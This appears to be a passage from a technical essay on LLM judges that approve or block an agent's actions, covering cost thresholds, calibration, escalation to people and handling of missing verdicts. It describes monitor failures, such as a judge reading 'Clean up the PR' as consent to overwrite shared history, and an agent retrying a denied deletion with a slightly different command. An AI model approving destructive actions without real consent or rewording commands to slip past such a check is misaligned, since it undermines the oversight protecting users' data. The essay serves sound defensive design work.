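If the judge gives a probability $p$ that an action is harmful, the costs of the two errors determine when to approve. Let $C_A$ be the cost of a false approval and $C_B$ the cost of a false block. Approving has an expected cost of $pC_A$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_B$. Approving is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

If losing the files is as bad as 99 needless blocks, the threshold is 1%. The software should then block a deletion even if the judge is 95% sure it's harmless.

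A judge that returns its more probable label at temperature 0 has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong block. An instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" lowers the threshold, but the developer has to measure by how much.

The formula works only if $p$ is calibrated. Suppose an overconfident judge reports the square of the true odds. A deletion with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, which the judge reports as 1 to 361, or 0.3%, so software with a 1% threshold approves it. That threshold is odds of 1 to 99, which the judge reports when the true odds are about 1 to 10, so the software approves every deletion with a true risk below 9%. Approving 1,000 deletions with a 5% risk would let through about 50 harmful ones, which the 1% threshold treats as equivalent to 4,950 needless blocks. Blocking all 1,000 would cause only 950 needless blocks.

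Recalibration can correct this kind of error if the scores still rank the actions usefully. It helps less when the judge writes its reasons first, because such judges' token probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Any threshold between 1% and 99% would then give almost the same decisions as the verdict.

The score behind OpenAI's original cutoff of 80 is better understood as a rating of how risky the action is than as a probability of harm. If it were a probability, approving everything below 80% would imply that a false block is four times as bad as a false approval. Knowing how bad each error is isn't enough to set a cutoff for a rating, so the developer also has to measure both error rates at several cutoffs. The developer has to measure them again after changing the scale or its description, since either change can shift the scores.

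### Reasoning before the verdict

For a small judge without hidden reasoning, the experiments on math and logic favor letting it reason freely and enforcing the schema only on the final answer. Free reasoning would take more time and tokens, as would a second call to fill in the schema. In Yang's tests, the model already took 1.3 seconds to judge an action, while the rules alone took about two milliseconds.

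Reasoning only about flagged actions keeps the average delay low. Suppose a one-token answer takes 0.3 seconds and an answer with reasoning takes three seconds. At Anthropic's rates, if one action in 100 is harmful, the first stage flags about 9% of actions, so the average check takes about 0.6 seconds.

Reasoning doesn't always make a judge safer, though. Anthropic's second stage overturns about one in nine of the first stage's correct flags. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history.

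A schema could include a separate field for consent, such as "the user's words that authorize this deletion", placed before the decision. Ordinary code could then detect an empty field. This is untested, and Anthropic reports that its attempts to fix the problem by changing the prompt did more harm than good. The judge might also copy a vague request into the field and treat it as permission.

### Asking a person

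An option to escalate gives the judge somewhere to put its doubt, but its value depends on the person who answers. Let $C_E$ be the cost of an interruption and $h$ the share of harmful actions that the person stops. If the person approves everything harmless, asking has an expected cost of

$$C_E + p(1-h)C_A$$

Suppose a false approval carries a penalty of 99, a false block 1 and an interruption 0.2. If the person it asks never errs, the software should approve actions with a risk below 0.2%, deny those above 80% and ask about the rest. If the person stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, asking never has the lowest expected penalty at any level of risk. Asking would be the best choice at some levels of risk only if the person stopped more than about 20% of harmful actions.

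People probably review requests less carefully when the software asks more often. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Part of that gap must exist because plans give people more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people read some requests closely. A judge that escalates three actions in 10,000 may therefore get better answers than one that escalates 300.

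An agent that has to ask a person overnight would have to wait until morning for an answer, and Anthropic's agent ends the run if it reaches its limit of denials with no user present. Returning the denial and its reason to the agent is less disruptive than waiting or ending the run. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. If the deletion judge denied a request, for example, the agent could move the directory to a trash folder instead.

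### A separate check for the worst outcomes

A model making a single judgment can overlook a severe hazard among ordinary considerations. The developer could use a second call to ask just whether the command would destroy the only copy of something, and block the command if the answer is yes.

If this check wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless actions that judge A would approve, it adds about 50 false blocks over 10,000 actions. If five of judge A's ten false approvals involve a sole copy and the check catches three of those five, there are about 16 false blocks for each prevented loss. It would catch fewer if both calls tend to make the same mistakes. Running the calls at the same time limits the delay to that of the slower one. The second call adds little cost when the provider can reuse its processing of the shared prompt, as Anthropic does between its two stages.

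Code can handle some hazards without a second judgment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision and treating a model's risk rating as optional input. Anthropic has a category of actions, such as sending private code outside the company, that its judge is never supposed to approve. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they block the rare legitimate case.

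Code can also supply a fact the judge is missing, which no arrangement of fields can do. Anthropic's software now shows the judge a code repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes. The software around the deletion judge could similarly search for another copy of `results_old` and put the result in the prompt.

### When no verdict arrives

The software needs a rule for timeouts, refusals and broken output. The first version of OpenAI's reviewer treated each as a denial with a risk score of 100 and allowed up to 90 seconds for an answer. AgentTrust returns "review" when its model is unavailable. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, sets a time limit for its judge and falls back to manual approval. In Strands Agents, an empty reply from the person being asked counts as a denial, and an error while asking ends the run.

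If 1% of calls return nothing, regardless of the action, blocking all of those actions adds 99 false blocks in the example of 10,000 actions, as many as judge B makes in total. Approving them all adds one false approval. At these rates, blocking is the better rule if a false approval does more harm than 99 false blocks.

But failures probably aren't random. Some judges refused to assess harmful content even though they could have answered in the right format, so missing verdicts may be more common for harmful actions. This strengthens the case for blocking an action when the verdict is missing. Failures can also cluster in long sessions. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex reviews that end without a verdict, for instance because the conversation has grown too long or the answer has reached its length limit. The software then denies the action, and the session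 stalls until a person steps in.

Retrying first would avoid many of these blocks when they are caused by a broken object or a lost connection, and would add only a few seconds. It won't help if the conversation is still too long. The software should also tell the agent why it blocked the action, or the agent may abandon a harmless plan because a server was slow. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex now reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

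### The case for a bare label

A judge that returns only "approve" or "deny" is fast and cheap to run, and its output is too short to be cut off. A developer who can read its token probabilities can also lower the approval threshold without rewriting the prompt.

The one-token stage of Anthropic's check approved fewer harmful actions than the full check, because its instructions favored blocking. A developer who cares mainly about false approvals, and whose agent recovers easily from a denial, could reasonably use that stage alone. The main drawback is that it blocks one harmless action in 12.

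An agent that receives only "deny" also doesn't know why its action was refused. It may retry a deletion with a slightly different command, or give up when making a backup would have been enough. The judge can write its reason after the label, and only when it denies. Approved actions then run without waiting for an explanation, and the agent still learns what to change after a denial.
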